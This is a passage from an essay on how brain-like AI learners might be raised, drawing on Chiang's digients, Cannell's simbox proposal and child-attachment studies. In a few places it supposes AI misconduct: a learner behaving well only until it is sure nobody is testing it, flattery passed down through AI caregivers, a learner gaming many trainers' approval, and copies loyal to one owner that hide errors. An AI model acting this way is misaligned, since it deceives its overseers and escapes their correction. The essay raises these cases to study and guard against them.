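In Ted Chiang's novella *The Lifecycle of Software Objects*, the company Blue Gamma tries a version of this plan with the software creatures it breeds, called digients. A new digient needs a few months of its own time to learn to see, move its limbs and understand how solid objects behave. Blue Gamma puts it through this stage in a "hothouse", a simulated environment that runs faster than real time, so the months take about a week. The company then switches to real time for language and social life. Trainers in Australia and England take over when the American office closes, so the digients can learn around the clock.

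Later in the story, researchers try to do without trainers. They copy digients that can already read, put them on private islands with libraries of text and software, and run the islands at hothouse speed, hoping a civilisation will develop. For a while the digients keep to their timetable out of habit, reading when it is time for school. With nobody to reinforce the routine, it falls apart, and they turn feral, dividing into loose troops and losing their skills. The researchers then add automated rewards and hardships. Some groups avoid going feral, but none progresses towards technology.

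Another firm breeds digients, called Sophonce, that can tolerate the hothouse. They are asocial and obsessive, and the few that turn out usable will happily study alone for weeks of subjective time. They are better at maths than the sociable digients. One of them, Drayta, can say little except that he wants to solve puzzles, and hardly anybody wants to spend time with him.

The Sophonce digients are fictional, but they illustrate a real trade-off in designing innate drives. A learner that needs company will do badly at high speed, but without that need, its caregivers have less influence over it. Approval Reward, the drive Byrnes hopes will lead a learner to adopt its caregivers' values, works only if the learner cares what they think of it.

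### Can experience be compressed?

Near the end of the novella, Ana, who has spent years raising a digient named Jax, tries to interest a robotics company in the sociable digients. The company wants a superhuman mind without the slow upbringing. She concludes that this is impossible because "experience is algorithmically incompressible". In computer science, data are incompressible if no shorter program can produce them. Ana means that the common sense a person gets from twenty years in the world takes twenty years to produce.

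Ana's claim covers both how many hours a mind has to live through and how many years everyone else has to wait for it. Running the mind faster shortens the wait without removing any of its experience, so it needn't take twenty calendar years. Only the hours with people have to happen at a human pace. Ana more or less grants this when she suggests to the company that digients in a large enough society could provide companionship for one another at hothouse speed, though she is far from confident that it would work.

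Developers of language models have also sped up learning without reducing the amount of experience it takes. The models picked up a great deal of common sense in months of training, but they did it by taking in far more material than a person ever could. Byrnes notes that raising a person to be a twenty-year-old engineer takes about twenty times as much computation as a year of that engineer's work. He quotes one estimate for AI, which he thinks was extrapolated from language models, that puts the ratio of training to a year of work at several hundred million.

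It is harder to say whether a learner could manage with fewer hours. Much of a childhood is repetition, which compression removes. Children also grow up competent with very different amounts of conversation, so at least some of it must be dispensable. And an adult brain keeps very little of what it takes in. Byrnes first guessed that it stores no more than ten gigabytes, equivalent to about 100 bits a second for 25 years, then raised the limit to 100 gigabytes after a reader reminded him of people who have memorised thousands of books. Both figures are tiny compared with what the eyes take in. But a developer could know that most of the input was unnecessary and still not know which part to leave out.

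Ana's claim is most convincing for dealings with other people. What a caregiver does next depends on what the learner has just done, so nobody can write out their relationship in advance and give it to the learner as a file. The learner finds out how the caregiver takes an apology by making one. Goldstein and Schwade's experiment with babies is a small example, in which speech that didn't depend on what the baby was doing didn't change its babbling.

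So Ana is wrong about the calendar time and probably wrong about the total number of hours, but she may be right that some of the live contact can't be replaced by anything shorter. Nobody knows how much, and the formula's result depends almost entirely on that amount.

### The pressure to skip the slow part

Byrnes worries that developers won't wait to find out. A team that left out human contact could finish an upbringing in 7.3 days, while a team that required 5,000 hours of it, one conversation at a time, would take 215 days. The faster team could make 29 attempts in that time. Ten consecutive attempts would take the faster team 73 days and the slower team almost six years. Running the ten in parallel would help only partly, because each new attempt is meant to correct what went wrong in the last one.

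The rival might skip human contact because it believes, even wrongly, that the contact is unnecessary, and it has a strong incentive to believe this. Its learner might be as capable as the careful team's and pass the same tests, and any harm to the learner's values might not show until much later.

The careful team can narrow the gap by holding several conversations at once, provided that developers can pool the lessons. With ten at once, its rival makes fewer than four attempts for each of the team's, and with a hundred the two make almost the same number. The wage bill stays the same because the caregivers work the same number of hours in total. The team could also save a checkpoint after a good early childhood and start later attempts from there, so that it goes through the slowest part only once.

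The same pressure applies to the learner's drives. A developer in a hurry would rather have a learner that studies contentedly by itself. In Chiang's story, Polytope, a company that plans a huge breeding programme for digital workers, turns down the sociable digients and wants only the Sophonce kind. It still accepts that someone has to spend time with the Sophonce digients, and tries to hire Ana to do it. A real developer might also drop the social drives because they slow training down, without ever deciding that kindness was unimportant.

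Byrnes concludes that researchers should look for any way to reduce live contact while still producing a learner with prosocial motives. He suspects that people learn more of their social behaviour by watching others than by interacting with them, and an artificial learner can watch video at any speed.

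## Could recordings, simulations or other AIs stand in for human caregivers?

### Watching people on video

Byrnes hopes that active watching could replace most live contact. A child on the sidelines can choose whom to watch, guess what they will do next, and practise it later. His impression is that educated Western parents overrate explicit teaching and feedback, which fits Lancy's findings.

Video would also let developers influence whom the learner admires, and so whose values it adopts. Parents have little say in this, and a teenager may look up to a classmate who shoplifts. Byrnes suggests that developers could label the people in a video as worth admiring or not, and set the learner's feelings about them to match. He doesn't know whether this would work.

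Recordings would certainly be cheap. A learner running a thousand times faster than real time could watch 100,000 hours of video in just over four days. If people labelled all of it in real time at $21 an hour, their wages would come to $2.1 million, slightly more than the cost of keeping one adult within call for a whole childhood. But developers would pay this only once, and shared among a million learners it would come to about two dollars each.

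The best-known evidence against learning from recordings comes from babies, who usually get worse at telling foreign speech sounds apart between six and twelve months. *Foreign-language experience in infancy* (Kuhl, Tsao and Liu, 2003) tested whether live sessions in Mandarin could reverse this in American nine-month-olds. One group had twelve 25-minute sessions over four weeks in which Mandarin speakers read to them and played with toys. A control group had the same sessions in English. Both groups were then tested on whether they turned their heads when one Mandarin consonant changed to another that English speakers find hard to distinguish. The Mandarin group scored 65.7% and the English group 56.7%, where guessing would give 50%. After five hours of Mandarin, the first group did about as well as babies in Taiwan who had heard it all their lives.

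Other babies watched the same speakers, books and toys on DVD, filmed so that the speaker seemed to look straight at them, or heard only the soundtrack. They heard about 50,000 syllables, compared with 33,000 in the live sessions, but did no better than the babies who had heard only English.

The babies who got recordings may have learned less partly because they paid less attention. Observers rated visual attention at 3.5 out of 5 with a live speaker, 2.8 with the video and 1.5 with the soundtrack. Yet the video group paid much more attention than the soundtrack group and learned no more. Only ten babies finished the live Mandarin sessions and fifteen the video ones, so the experiment could have missed a modest benefit from video.

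Kuhl and colleagues suggest that a live speaker motivates a baby to learn, and that her gaze at whatever she is naming may help the baby pick out the word. They point to similar results in birds. White-crowned sparrows reject another species' song on tape but learn it from a live tutor. Young birds can also learn a recorded song if they press a key to play it, so a recording may be enough when the learner has some control over it.

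Later work on video calls suggests that young children can learn from a screen when the person on it responds to them. In 2014 Sarah Roseberry, Kathy Hirsh-Pasek and Roberta Golinkoff reported that two-year-olds learned new verbs from someone on a live video call, much as they did from someone in the room, but not from a recording of a call with another child. This counts against sped-up video as a substitute for caregivers, because it can't respond to the learner.

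Older children can learn a lot by watching, especially where adults expect them to. In a 2009 study by Maricela Correa-Chávez and Barbara Rogoff, children waited while an adult showed a sibling how to make a toy. Guatemalan Mayan children from traditional families watched more closely than European American children and needed less help when they later made the toy themselves. This supports Byrnes, although the Mayan children had years of practice at learning this way around people who were physically present.

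It is doubtful that any of this tells us much about values. Language models have learned dozens of languages from recorded text without a live tutor, so the Mandarin result reflects how babies choose what to learn from, which developers needn't copy. A developer can make a learner attend to every frame of a video. But a learner that can predict exactly what an honest person on the screen will do next may still have no wish to be honest. Byrnes's labels are meant to give it that wish, and experiments on consonants can't show whether they would.

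Video's main weakness is that nobody in it reacts to the learner. The learner can watch a thousand people apologise without ever having to apologise itself. Recordings also do little to engage Approval Reward, the drive to be well thought of, because the people in them have no opinion of the learner. Admiration is also a crude label, since a learner that admires a brave and generous person may pick up his contempt for people who are less brave.

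### Growing up in a simulated society

In a simulated society, the other inhabitants would react to what the learner did. In *LOVE in a simbox is all you need* (2022), Jake Cannell proposes virtual worlds, or "simboxes", in which human-level agents would grow up, cooperate and compete without knowing they were in a simulation. LOVE stands for "Learning Other's Values or Empowerment". The worlds would have magic in place of advanced technology, and their inhabitants would have no concept of a computer.

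Cannell expects each agent to begin selfishly, by seeking empowerment, roughly as much control over its own future as possible. This keeps it exploring and learning when nobody is rewarding it. To get on in a society it must predict other agents, so it gradually learns what they want. The hard part is making it care, which means somehow connecting this knowledge to its own motives. Developers can't build this connection in advance because they don't know where in the network the knowledge will form.

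Cannell thinks evolution solved this problem with simple innate circuits that become active in roughly the same situations as the learned knowledge, so the brain can find the right connection by correlation. As a shortcut, developers could raise a first batch of agents, find the part of each network that represents other agents' interests, and build a pruned copy into the next batch as its innate circuit. Concern for others should take over from the selfish drive by adulthood, though Cannell acknowledges that this handover could be tricky to balance.

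One proposed test ends with an agent that has won supreme power having to choose between ruling alone and dying to resurrect everyone else. Human judges score its conduct, but the agent never learns its score and so can't learn to please them. Cannell worries about religion for the same reason. An agent that expects a god to reward it after death has a selfish motive for behaving well, so the designers would need to create worlds where nobody believes in such judgement.

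A simbox is therefore mainly a way to test designs. Once developers found a design whose learners reliably became altruistic, they would normally train a new learner of that design in the real world, which Cannell estimates would take about one extra training run. The new learner would not start out altruistic, but its design would make it likely to become so. Cannell would also let a few especially promising agents leave the simulation with their minds intact.

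He has an answer to the worry that values learned in a world of wizards won't suit ours. The agents would learn to increase other people's empowerment, meaning their ability to achieve whatever they want, so they wouldn't need to know human wishes beforehand. That would help, but people sometimes want less power. A woman who gives her savings to her daughter has fewer options afterwards, and an agent trying to increase her empowerment would have a reason to talk her out of the gift.

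The greater difficulty is that the test relies on the agent never having heard of simulations, so that it can't behave well merely because it suspects it is in one. A learner that has read the internet knows that people test AIs, and it may behave well until it is sure nobody is testing it. Good results from an agent without that knowledge are some evidence about the design, but they can't rule out this behavior in a learner that has it. Byrnes also doubts that sandbox tests would be enough on their own.

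A simbox may not save much time, and it may still need people. Cannell thinks a large speedup for a single brain-sized mind is unlikely because of the way current chips handle memory. He estimates that a cluster of a thousand graphics chips could run 100 to 1,000 agents at human speed or faster if the agents shared most of what was in their memories. He also thinks human players might have to enter the simulation to get the first population started. Those players would be the agents' first caregivers, and much might depend on how well they did the job.

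### AI caregivers

Developers already use AI systems to shape the values of other AI systems. In constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, people write a list of principles, and a language model judges many of the answers against them. First the model answers a provocative request, criticises its answer using one of the principles, and rewrites it. The developers then train it on the rewritten answers. Next it produces pairs of answers, and a model picks the one in each pair that better fits a principle. The developers use these choices to train a second model to score new answers, then use reinforcement learning to train the first model to give answers that score highly. In the original version, people still judged which answers were helpful, while the AI judged which were harmless.

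By 2025 developers were also having models grade one another's answers against detailed checklists, even for tasks with no single right answer, such as creative writing. The constitution Anthropic published for its model Claude in January 2026 is much longer than the original list and gives reasons for its guidance. Claude uses it to write practice conversations and rank possible answers.

All of this is closer to marking homework than to raising a child. Still, a developer could give a language model a similar document and have it keep a brain-like learner company all day. Babies will learn from an app that responds at the right moment, so the company needn't always be human, at least for simple things.

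An AI caregiver would almost eliminate the wage bill. A person talking nonstop produces about 3.3 tokens a second, so 5,000 hours of talk is about 60 million tokens. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, that costs $600, compared with $105,000 for a human caregiver paid $21 an hour. A million separate upbringings would cost $600 million, which the industry could afford. To sound normal to a learner running a thousand times faster than a human, the caregiver would have to produce about 3,300 tokens a second, but developers could also run the learner more slowly.

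What worries me less is cost than error.

 Suppose that the document tells the caregiver to encourage kindness, and the caregiver is slightly too willing to count comforting falsehoods as kind. The learner tells someone that a dull poem is wonderful, and the caregiver approves. When that learner grows up and looks after the next one, it starts with a laxer idea of kindness and adds some error of its own. The document still has the same words in it, but each generation interprets them in the way the last one taught. (Traits may also pass between related models through data that seem to have nothing to do with them, which the section on merging takes up.)

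A simple model shows how much human checking could help. Let d be how far one generation's values have drifted from the intended ones, b the new error that each generation adds in the same direction, and k the share of the total that human checkers remove. The next generation's drift is then:

d′ = (1 − k)(d + b)

Without any checks, the drift after ten generations is 10b. If people remove a fifth of the drift in each generation, it never exceeds 4b, however many generations follow. But checkers can remove only the errors they notice. If they also like hearing that their poems are wonderful, k is close to zero for flattery, and that error keeps growing.

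Even if a good caregiver must have had a good caregiver itself, the chain would in practice be short, because the first AI caregiver could be a language model that learned from human writing and human judgements and never had a childhood. Human children get innate drives from their genes as well as lessons from their parents, which may be one reason why cruel parents often have kind children. A learner with well-designed drives might have similar protection against a caregiver's mistakes.

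Those drives could also make an AI caregiver less suitable. If Approval Reward doesn't respond to a language model's praise, the caregiver loses much of its influence. If it does, the learner may grow up wanting approval from software, which it could easily get from another program after it leaves home.

### Copies raising one another

Developers could also let learners keep each other company. The closest human case is one Anna Freud and Sophie Dann described in 1951. TCJ's *‘An Experiment in Group Upbringing’ by Anna Freud and Sophie Dann* recounts how six young children came to England after Russian forces freed them from the Terezin concentration camp, and were cared for there for a year by staff that included workers from Freud's Hampstead nursery. According to the '45 Aid Society's *Bulldogs Bank*, named after the house where they stayed, all six had lived in the camp's ward for motherless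 children, with no toys and only a bare yard to play in.

Freud and Dann found the six children, who were about three years old, wild and hostile towards adults but devoted to one another. They shared food, took turns unprompted, and couldn't bear to be apart. Freud and Dann judged them anxious and difficult, but not delinquent or psychotic. Children can apparently give each other a lot of the affection that usually comes from parents, and learn some fairness in the process. But adults had fed and looked after these children in the camp, however inadequately, and the study had no comparison group.

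Experiments on rhesus monkeys do have comparison groups. Researchers raised some monkeys for their first six months in small groups of the same age, without their mothers or any other adults. *Biological Contribution to Social Influences on Alcohol Drinking* reports that these monkeys bonded with each other but were more fearful and explored less than monkeys raised by their mothers. At about four years old, they also drank more sweetened alcohol when researchers offered it. *Primates in Alcohol Research* reports that they were socially inept as adults, and that keepers often had to remove them from their groups because they were too aggressive.

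*Individual Differences in Alcohol-Induced Aggression* suggests a likely reason. Among rhesus monkeys and their relatives, mothers play a large part in teaching the young to restrain their aggression. In a group of infants, no one has learned that restraint yet.

The harm varies between studies and species. *Early social adversity modulates the relation between attention biases and socioemotional behaviour* found more anxious behaviour in young macaques that grew up without their mothers, with an average score of 2.35, compared with 1.52 for those that grew up with them (figures from a 2025 *Author Correction*). But the motherless monkeys also tended to rank lower in their groups, which could itself cause anxiety. *Nursery- vs. Mother-Reared Baboons* notes that the abnormal behaviour of nursery-reared rhesus monkeys lasts into adulthood, while in pigtail macaques, a closely related species,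 it tends to fade. A fairly small innate difference may therefore determine whether an animal recovers from a childhood without adults.

A group of copies from the same checkpoint would have even less to teach each other than infant monkeys do, because at first they would all know the same things and have the same blind spots. But developers could first raise one copy with human caregivers and then put it in charge of younger ones. It could teach them restraint as a mother monkey does, though, like any other AI caregiver, it would also pass on its own errors.

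### The Sophonce digients as a test case

The Sophonce digients in Chiang's novella were meant to manage without people, so their designers built the engine that generates them to favour obsessive personalities. Their obsessiveness therefore can't simply be blamed on solitary study.

Other digients in the story help to separate temperament from upbringing. Andro, a Sophonce digient, gets personal training from his owner, Bryce Talbot, and is still obsessive, but about Talbot. When a company tries out copies of Andro as personal assistants, they refuse to work for anyone else. The company disguises each new owner with Talbot's face and voice, but this fools the copies for a couple of hours at most. The sociable digients that turn feral on their islands don't become obsessive. So in the story, obsessiveness comes from the engine, and upbringing affects what a digient becomes obsessed with.

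To get people to spend time with Sophonce digients, Polytope makes its trainers wear a patch that doses them with bonding drugs whenever they are with a particular digient.

Chiang invented all of this, but a real developer could run the experiment properly. The developer could start many copies of a learner from one checkpoint, give some of them human caregivers and the others a substitute, and repeat the comparison with learners that have different innate drives. Some of the learners tested would need to want company. If the developer tested only learners like the Sophonce digients, chosen because they do well alone, the substitutes would seem to work no matter what they left out.

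## Does a child need one lasting caregiver, or will many do?

The learner would probably have many caregivers, whether they were people or programs. Human employees work in shifts and change jobs, so it might meet hundreds of people and know none of them for long. Psychologists have studied children who grew up in roughly this way in communes, nurseries and forager camps. Most of these studies measure attachment, not good values. They are still relevant because Byrnes's hopes for Approval Reward depend on the learner caring what particular people think of it, and attachment is the closest thing to this that anyone has measured in babies.

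### The Strange Situation

Attachment is the bond that makes young children go to particular people for comfort when they are frightened or upset. The psychologist Mary Ainsworth devised the standard test for it, the Strange Situation, for babies of about one. A mother and her baby go into an unfamiliar room with toys, and a stranger joins them. The mother leaves twice, for about three minutes each time, and observers concentrate on what the baby does when she comes back.

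A baby with a secure attachment is usually somewhat upset when its mother leaves and calms down when she returns. An avoidant baby keeps away from her. A resistant baby, which some researchers call ambivalent, wants to be held but struggles against it, and may still be upset three minutes later. Researchers later added a disorganised category for babies with no consistent way of coping, who might cling to their mother one moment and avoid her the next. In most studies, 65% to 70% of babies are secure with their mothers.

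The test describes a relationship, so the same baby can be secure with one parent and insecure with the other. Its usual categories mean little for a child who has hardly formed an attachment. For this reason, when Zeanah, Smyke and colleagues (2005) used the test with 95 children in Bucharest institutions, in *Attachment in Institutionalized and Community Children in Romania*, they also rated, on a five-point scale, how far each child had formed an attachment. Developers would have the same difficulty with an artificial learner. If it kept working calmly when its caregiver left the room, it might be secure or avoidant, or it might have no social drives.

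### Nights in the kibbutz

An Israeli kibbutz is a cooperative community whose members once raised their children collectively. Babies spent the day in an infants' house with professional caregivers, and in many kibbutzim they slept there too. By the 1980s some kibbutzim had switched to having children sleep at their parents' homes and others had not, which gave researchers a natural experiment.

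Sagi, Van IJzendoorn and colleagues (1994), in *Sleeping Out of Home in a Kibbutz Communal Arrangement*, compared 23 babies who slept communally with 25 who slept at home. The babies were 14 to 22 months old, and each came from a different infants' house. Both groups spent about nine hours a day, six days a week, in these houses, where two caregivers typically looked after six babies. In the Strange Situation, 80% of the home sleepers were securely attached to their mothers, compared with 48% of the communal sleepers. All the insecure babies were classified as resistant. Adding the disorganised category lowers the secure figures to 60% and 26%, but the gap stays about the same.

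The most likely explanation is the care babies received when they woke at night. Aviezer, Van IJzendoorn and colleagues (1994) explain in *"Children of the Dream" Revisited* that two watchwomen looked after all of a kibbutz's children under twelve at night, making rounds and listening over an intercom, and that the women changed every week. Babies who slept communally cried at night about ten times a week, and someone they barely knew came to them. Sagi and colleagues suggest that the babies experienced their mothers as inconsistent, because the mothers were attentive all afternoon and then unavailable until morning.

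The people who rated the tapes did not know where each baby slept. The two groups were also similar in temperament, in how the mothers played with their babies, and in the quality of daytime care. Mothers of babies who slept at home went away more often, so total separation can't explain the result. But nobody assigned families to sleeping arrangements at random, and Aviezer and colleagues note that the kibbutzim with communal sleeping tended to be more traditional in other ways. With only 48 babies, the true gap could be much smaller or larger.

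For a learner with many trainers, the babies who slept at home are as relevant as those who slept communally. They too spent most of their waking hours with paid caregivers and other babies, yet they were at least as likely to be securely attached to their mothers as babies elsewhere. Sharing the daytime care did no visible harm to that relationship.

Children who slept communally could also form attachments to their caregivers. In an earlier study, 53% of them were secure with their caregiver, whether or not they were secure with their parents. When researchers assessed most of these children again at five, those who had been secure with the caregiver tended to be more empathic, dominant, independent and purposeful in kindergarten. Security with either parent predicted none of these traits. Aviezer and colleagues suggest that each relationship has most influence in settings like the one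 where it formed, and kindergarten resembles the infants' house. In a later analysis, the best predictor was a child's combined security with mother, father and caregiver.

Kibbutz children grew up much like other Israelis in their education and marriages, and they rarely became delinquent. Several studies found that they were somewhat less inclined to form intimate friendships, which may be a lasting effect of communal sleeping. By the early 1990s, only three of the country's 260 kibbutzim still had children sleep communally.

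### Well-staffed nurseries in London

Unlike the kibbutz babies, whose parents stayed, the 65 children Barbara Tizard began studying in the 1960s had entered residential nurseries in London at birth or soon afterwards. The nurseries had plenty of staff, toys and books, but the staff changed constantly and were discouraged from becoming close to individual children. Tizard found that by age four and a half, the average child had had about fifty caregivers.

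Between the ages of two and four, 24 of the children were adopted, 15 went back to their birth families and 26 stayed. Zeanah and colleagues describe those 26 at age four. Eight were withdrawn and unresponsive, with no sign of attachment to anyone in particular. Ten sought attention from near-strangers as readily as from people they knew. The other eight had become attached to a particular member of staff.

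Children in wartime nurseries had behaved similarly. *Infants Without Families* (Freud and Burlingham, 1944) describes small children running up to visitors they had never met to show off their shoes and dresses. Although the children enjoyed one another's company, they kept looking for adults to treat as parents, and found them among the staff.

Tizard and Jill Hodges followed the London children to age eight and then to sixteen. Most of the adopted children formed close relationships with their new parents, and did so more often than those who had gone back to their birth families. According to the Therapeutic Care Journal's review of Tizard's *Adoption*, she found quite the opposite of the irreparable damage that many people at the time would have expected. Outside the family, however, both groups at sixteen were still more eager for adults' attention than their classmates were, had more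 trouble with other teenagers, and were less likely to have a special friend.

The difficulties with other teenagers appeared in both adopted and returned children, so the nurseries are a plausible cause. Another plausible cause is that the children came from families that couldn't keep them. The sample is small, and adoptive parents did not choose children at random.

### Many caregivers who stay

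In 1987, Edward Tronick, Gilda Morelli and Steve Winn reported that four-month-old babies among the Efe, foragers in the Congo Basin, spent about 60% of the day in physical contact with people other than their mothers. Sapiens, an anthropology magazine, describes a study of the BaYaka, another forager people of the region, in which researchers followed children under four and recorded who was with them every 30 seconds. People other than the mother gave around 40% of the close care, and a child had an average of 14 people within arm's reach over the day. Mothers responded to slightly less than half of the crying, and other people soothed the rest.

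Such figures may understate the mother's importance. Tanaka, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing Mother–Child Closeness and Cooperative Caregiving*, used one method to compare two peoples whom anthropologists had placed at opposite extremes, the !Xun of Namibia, whose childcare supposedly centred on the mother, and the Baka of Cameroon, who supposedly shared it. The data covered more than 500 hours of observations of 40 children under five. Among those younger than 30 months, !Xun mothers were holding the child in 27% of the intervals and Baka mothers in 28%. Other people were holding the child in 15% of intervals among the !Xun and 24% among the Baka. So other people held the Baka children more, while their mothers held them about as much as !Xun mothers did.

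The observations covered only the daytime, but forager babies normally sleep beside their mothers. Aviezer and colleagues cite a sample of 183 societies, none of which had babies sleep away from their parents.

These studies describe care but give little evidence about how the children turn out. *Sensitive responsiveness and multiple caregiving networks among Mbendjele BaYaka hunter-gatherers* (2023) notes the criticism that attachment researchers have mostly studied Western families, and so know too little about children with several caregivers. Still, people have raised children this way for a very long time, and the children evidently grow into capable adults who can live together.

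### Practice babies

American home-economics courses came closer to what an AI company might do. From 1919 until the 1960s, Cornell University borrowed babies from orphanages and welfare agencies so that students could practise being mothers. Several students lived with a baby in a "practice apartment" and took turns looking after it under a supervisor, following the scientific principles of the time. After about a year the baby went back to the agency, usually for adoption, and the students started again with another baby. Dozens of colleges had similar programmes.

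The practice babies had keen, well-supervised caregivers, but all of those caregivers left. The babies' later lives would be very informative, but hardly anyone followed them up, and many were hard to trace because they had been adopted under new names. In 1961 Bruce Gardner and co-authors compared a small group of former practice babies with other children of their age and found no clear harm. This is mildly reassuring about a year of rotating caregivers followed by a permanent family, but the study didn't cover children whose caregivers rotated throughout childhood.

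### What matters besides the number?

| Childhood | Number of caregivers | Turnover | At night | Personal commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kibbutz, communal sleeping | Parents and a few staff | Parents stay, some staff leave | Watchwomen who change weekly | High by day |
| Kibbutz, home sleeping | Parents and a few staff | Parents stay, some staff leave | Parents | High |
| London nurseries | About 50 by age four and a half | High | Staff on shift | Discouraged |
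| BaYaka camps | About 14 within reach in a day | Low | Mother | High, often from relatives |
| Practice babies | Several students at a time | Everyone leaves within a year or so | A student | Keen but temporary |

The number of caregivers predicts little on its own, since a BaYaka child has many more than a kibbutz child. Whether a caregiver was available at night made a large difference to attachment in the kibbutz study, but the later effects seem modest.

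Turnover is harder to judge, partly because the usual measure, the share of staff who leave each year, is misleading. A survey in the 1960s found that 25% to 33% of kibbutz caregivers left each year. The figure was about 30% in the St Petersburg orphanages that Groark, McCall and colleagues set out to improve in *The Effects of Improving Caregiving on Early Development*. The rates were similar, but the orphanages also moved children to new groups at about 3, 9, 12 and 24 months, and staff worked shifts that could last 24 hours or more, followed by days off. A child there might meet 60 to 100 caregivers in two years and was unlikely to see the same one two days in a row. Van IJzendoorn, Palacios and Sonuga-Barke (2011) give a similar range for institutions more widely, 50 to 100 caregivers in the first 19 months.

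The St Petersburg staff also avoided becoming fond of the children. They wanted to spare themselves the pain of parting, and they thought affection would make it harder for the children to cope with the harsher orphanages they would go to next. In three hours of observation, the staff spent about 17 minutes starting interactions with the youngest babies and a little over two minutes responding to anything the babies did.

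Groark and colleagues tried to separate the effects of warmth and stability. In one orphanage they trained the staff to be warmer and more responsive. They also split groups of 12 to 14 children in half, gave each half two main caregivers on staggered shifts, and stopped moving the children to new groups. This reduced the number of caregivers a child would meet in two years by 60% to 80%. A second orphanage got only the training, and a third got neither. By 2003 the children in the first orphanage had improved mentally, socially and physically, and the full report in 2008 found larger gains there than with training alone. *Improving care quality and preventing maltreatment in institutional care* reports benefits up to six years later.

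That is the best evidence that stability helps children beyond what warmth does, but it comes from only three orphanages, and smaller groups may account for some of the gain. A comparison within one Romanian institution also suggests that stability helps, though the deprivation there went far beyond changing staff. Children on a unit that had cut the number of caregivers each child had in a week from 17 to four showed fewer signs of withdrawal and indiscriminate friendliness.

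Researchers have isolated commitment less well than any other variable. *Attachment Styles in Children Living in Alternative Care*, a review, cites a small study by Howes and Segal in which children in an institution were more likely to be securely attached if their caregiver was sensitive and if they had lived there longer. But a caregiver can respond sensitively to a child without being committed to them. Commitment and low turnover also usually occur together, because people who care about a child tend to stay. My best guess is that children can do well with many caregivers if a few of them stay and care about the child, but no study varies commitment alone.

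### Did anyone measure values?

A few researchers did study morality. *Moral development* (Ziv, Shulman and Schleifer, 1979) compared 610 kibbutz and city children in grades three to six. The two groups did not differ significantly in their stage of moral judgement, or in whether they responded to wrongdoing with guilt and confession. City children expressed more fear and were more punitive towards wrongdoers.

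For *Kibbutz, Israeli city, and American children's moral reasoning about prosocial moral conflicts* (1986), Fuchs, Eisenberg and colleagues gave third graders four dilemmas about helping someone. The three groups reasoned in broadly similar ways, but kibbutz children referred more often to the humanness of the person in need and to laws and norms they had made their own. In the *Israeli Moral Development Study, 1969-1978*, Snarey, Reimer and Kohlberg interviewed 92 young people up to three times about dilemmas such as whether a man should steal a drug to save his wife. In the published results, their reasoning advanced with age, much as Kohlberg's theory predicts.

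So a collective upbringing doesn't seem to prevent ordinary moral development. But these studies compare whole ways of life, and a kibbutz differs from a city in much more than childcare. They also measure what children say about right and wrong, and a learner might give excellent answers without caring about morality.

Aviezer and colleagues cite a finding by Richman that kibbutz kindergarten children helped more when their parents and caregivers had grown up on a kibbutz, and shared more when their caregivers had. Richman thought that these adults expected more helping and sharing. If so, a child with many caregivers may learn values best when the caregivers agree. Kibbutz members agreed because they had built their lives around the same ideals, but trainers whom a company recruits from a large online pool would not start out with that agreement.

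### One learner and many trainers

A child who needs care at night can't wait until morning for a familiar caregiver, but developers can pause a learner until one of its usual caregivers is back. This avoids the problem in kibbutzim where unfamiliar adults looked after children at night, as long as developers don't use a stranger to save time.

Developers could also borrow the St Petersburg rota, in which the two main caregivers each worked 40 hours a week. If they took turns with a single learner, they could provide 5,000 hours of human contact in about fourteen months. It is much more realistic to ask two people to stay for fourteen months, as one job among several in their careers, than for eighteen years. If the learner ran fast whenever it was alone, it would live through about twenty years of its own time in those fourteen months, and both caregivers would have been there for its whole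 life.

A learner with a large, changing staff of trainers would get a lot of practice at telling them apart, much as children quickly learn which grandparent allows sweets before dinner. With forty trainers, it might learn that one dislikes excuses, another never checks the accounts, and a third enjoys flattery, and it could earn approval from all of them without adopting any one standard. This is speculation, but it fits the kibbutz finding that a relationship's influence may be strongest in settings like the one where it formed.

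A caregiver who stays is better able to notice problems because she remembers, for example, that the learner told her a different story last month. Developers could give each new trainer a full record of earlier conversations, but someone starting a shift is unlikely to read three weeks of them first. In Chiang's novella, a digient called Lolly bumps into a bridge and swears. The company searches its recordings and traces the word to Stefan, a trainer in the Australian office, who had been swearing during sessions for weeks without anyone noticing. If Stefan had been teaching the digients to make excuses instead, a keyword search would not have found it.

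The London nurseries suggest another risk. If a learner keeps learning after release, and a stranger's approval counts for as much as that of the people who raised it, it may take its values from whoever talks to it most. Treating everyone alike might still look ideal in a product with millions of users. Some of the nursery children were friendly to everyone, but that is not quite the same as valuing everyone's approval equally, and nobody tested whether these children were also easier to lead astray.

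### One caregiver and ten thousand copies

Copying creates the reverse problem, in which one caregiver has many learners. Suppose Maria spends two years raising a learner and the developers then make 10,000 copies of it. Every copy would remember her teaching it to apologise. If she spent all of her 2,000 working hours a year talking to them one at a time, each would get 12 minutes a year. She couldn't remember what each had told her the year before, and most would know her far better than she knew them.

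Something like this happens to schoolteachers. One who has taught for forty years may have had a thousand pupils, and many of them remember her clearly long after she has forgotten their names. Being forgotten rarely harms them, but she knew each of them at the time, they also had families, and they expected to leave at the end of the year. Maria has never met most of the copies, even though each remembers a childhood with her.

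*Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI* (Rousse, 2026) includes reciprocity, accountability, autonomy and non-domination among the conditions of ethical care. Maria can't provide reciprocity, however kind she is. Whether this matters to a copy depends on its drives. If its good conduct relies on her regular approval, it will have to do without that approval almost immediately. It might keep behaving well by imagining what she would say, as adults do with parents who have died, or it might look for approval elsewhere.

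The developers could prepare the learner for the fork by telling it what is going to happen, introducing other people while Maria is still around, and making sure each copy starts out with someone who has time for it. They might also be tempted to build an imitation of Maria that could talk to every copy at once. If the copies found out, they would know that the people who taught them honesty had deceived them about the person they trusted most.

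### Loyal only to Talbot

Andro, a digient in Chiang's story, had all the personal attention that the nursery children lacked. His copies refuse to work for anyone but his owner, Bryce Talbot.

This is a commercial failure for the company, because it can't sell the copies. It would be much more serious if Talbot wanted to use them. Ten thousand capable assistants that obey only him would give him a great deal of power, just because he raised them. Any learner that mainly wants the approval of a single caregiver carries some of this risk. Andro is an extreme case, since he comes from an engine that favours obsessive personalities, but ordinary people have also done terrible things for someone they loved.

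Several caregivers would make this less likely, especially if they sometimes disagreed in front of the learner and explained why. The learner would then see that people it admired could be wrong. Kibbutz babies could form secure attachments to a mother, a father and a paid caregiver at the same time, so secure attachments needn't be exclusive.

Developers could also test for exclusive loyalty directly by having the learner's favorite caregiver ask it to hide an error in the accounts from the other caregivers. If it agreed, it would have learned to please her without learning to be honest. Developers would need to find this out before copying the learner, because every copy would start with the same loyalty.

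## Are there early experiences that cannot be supplied later?

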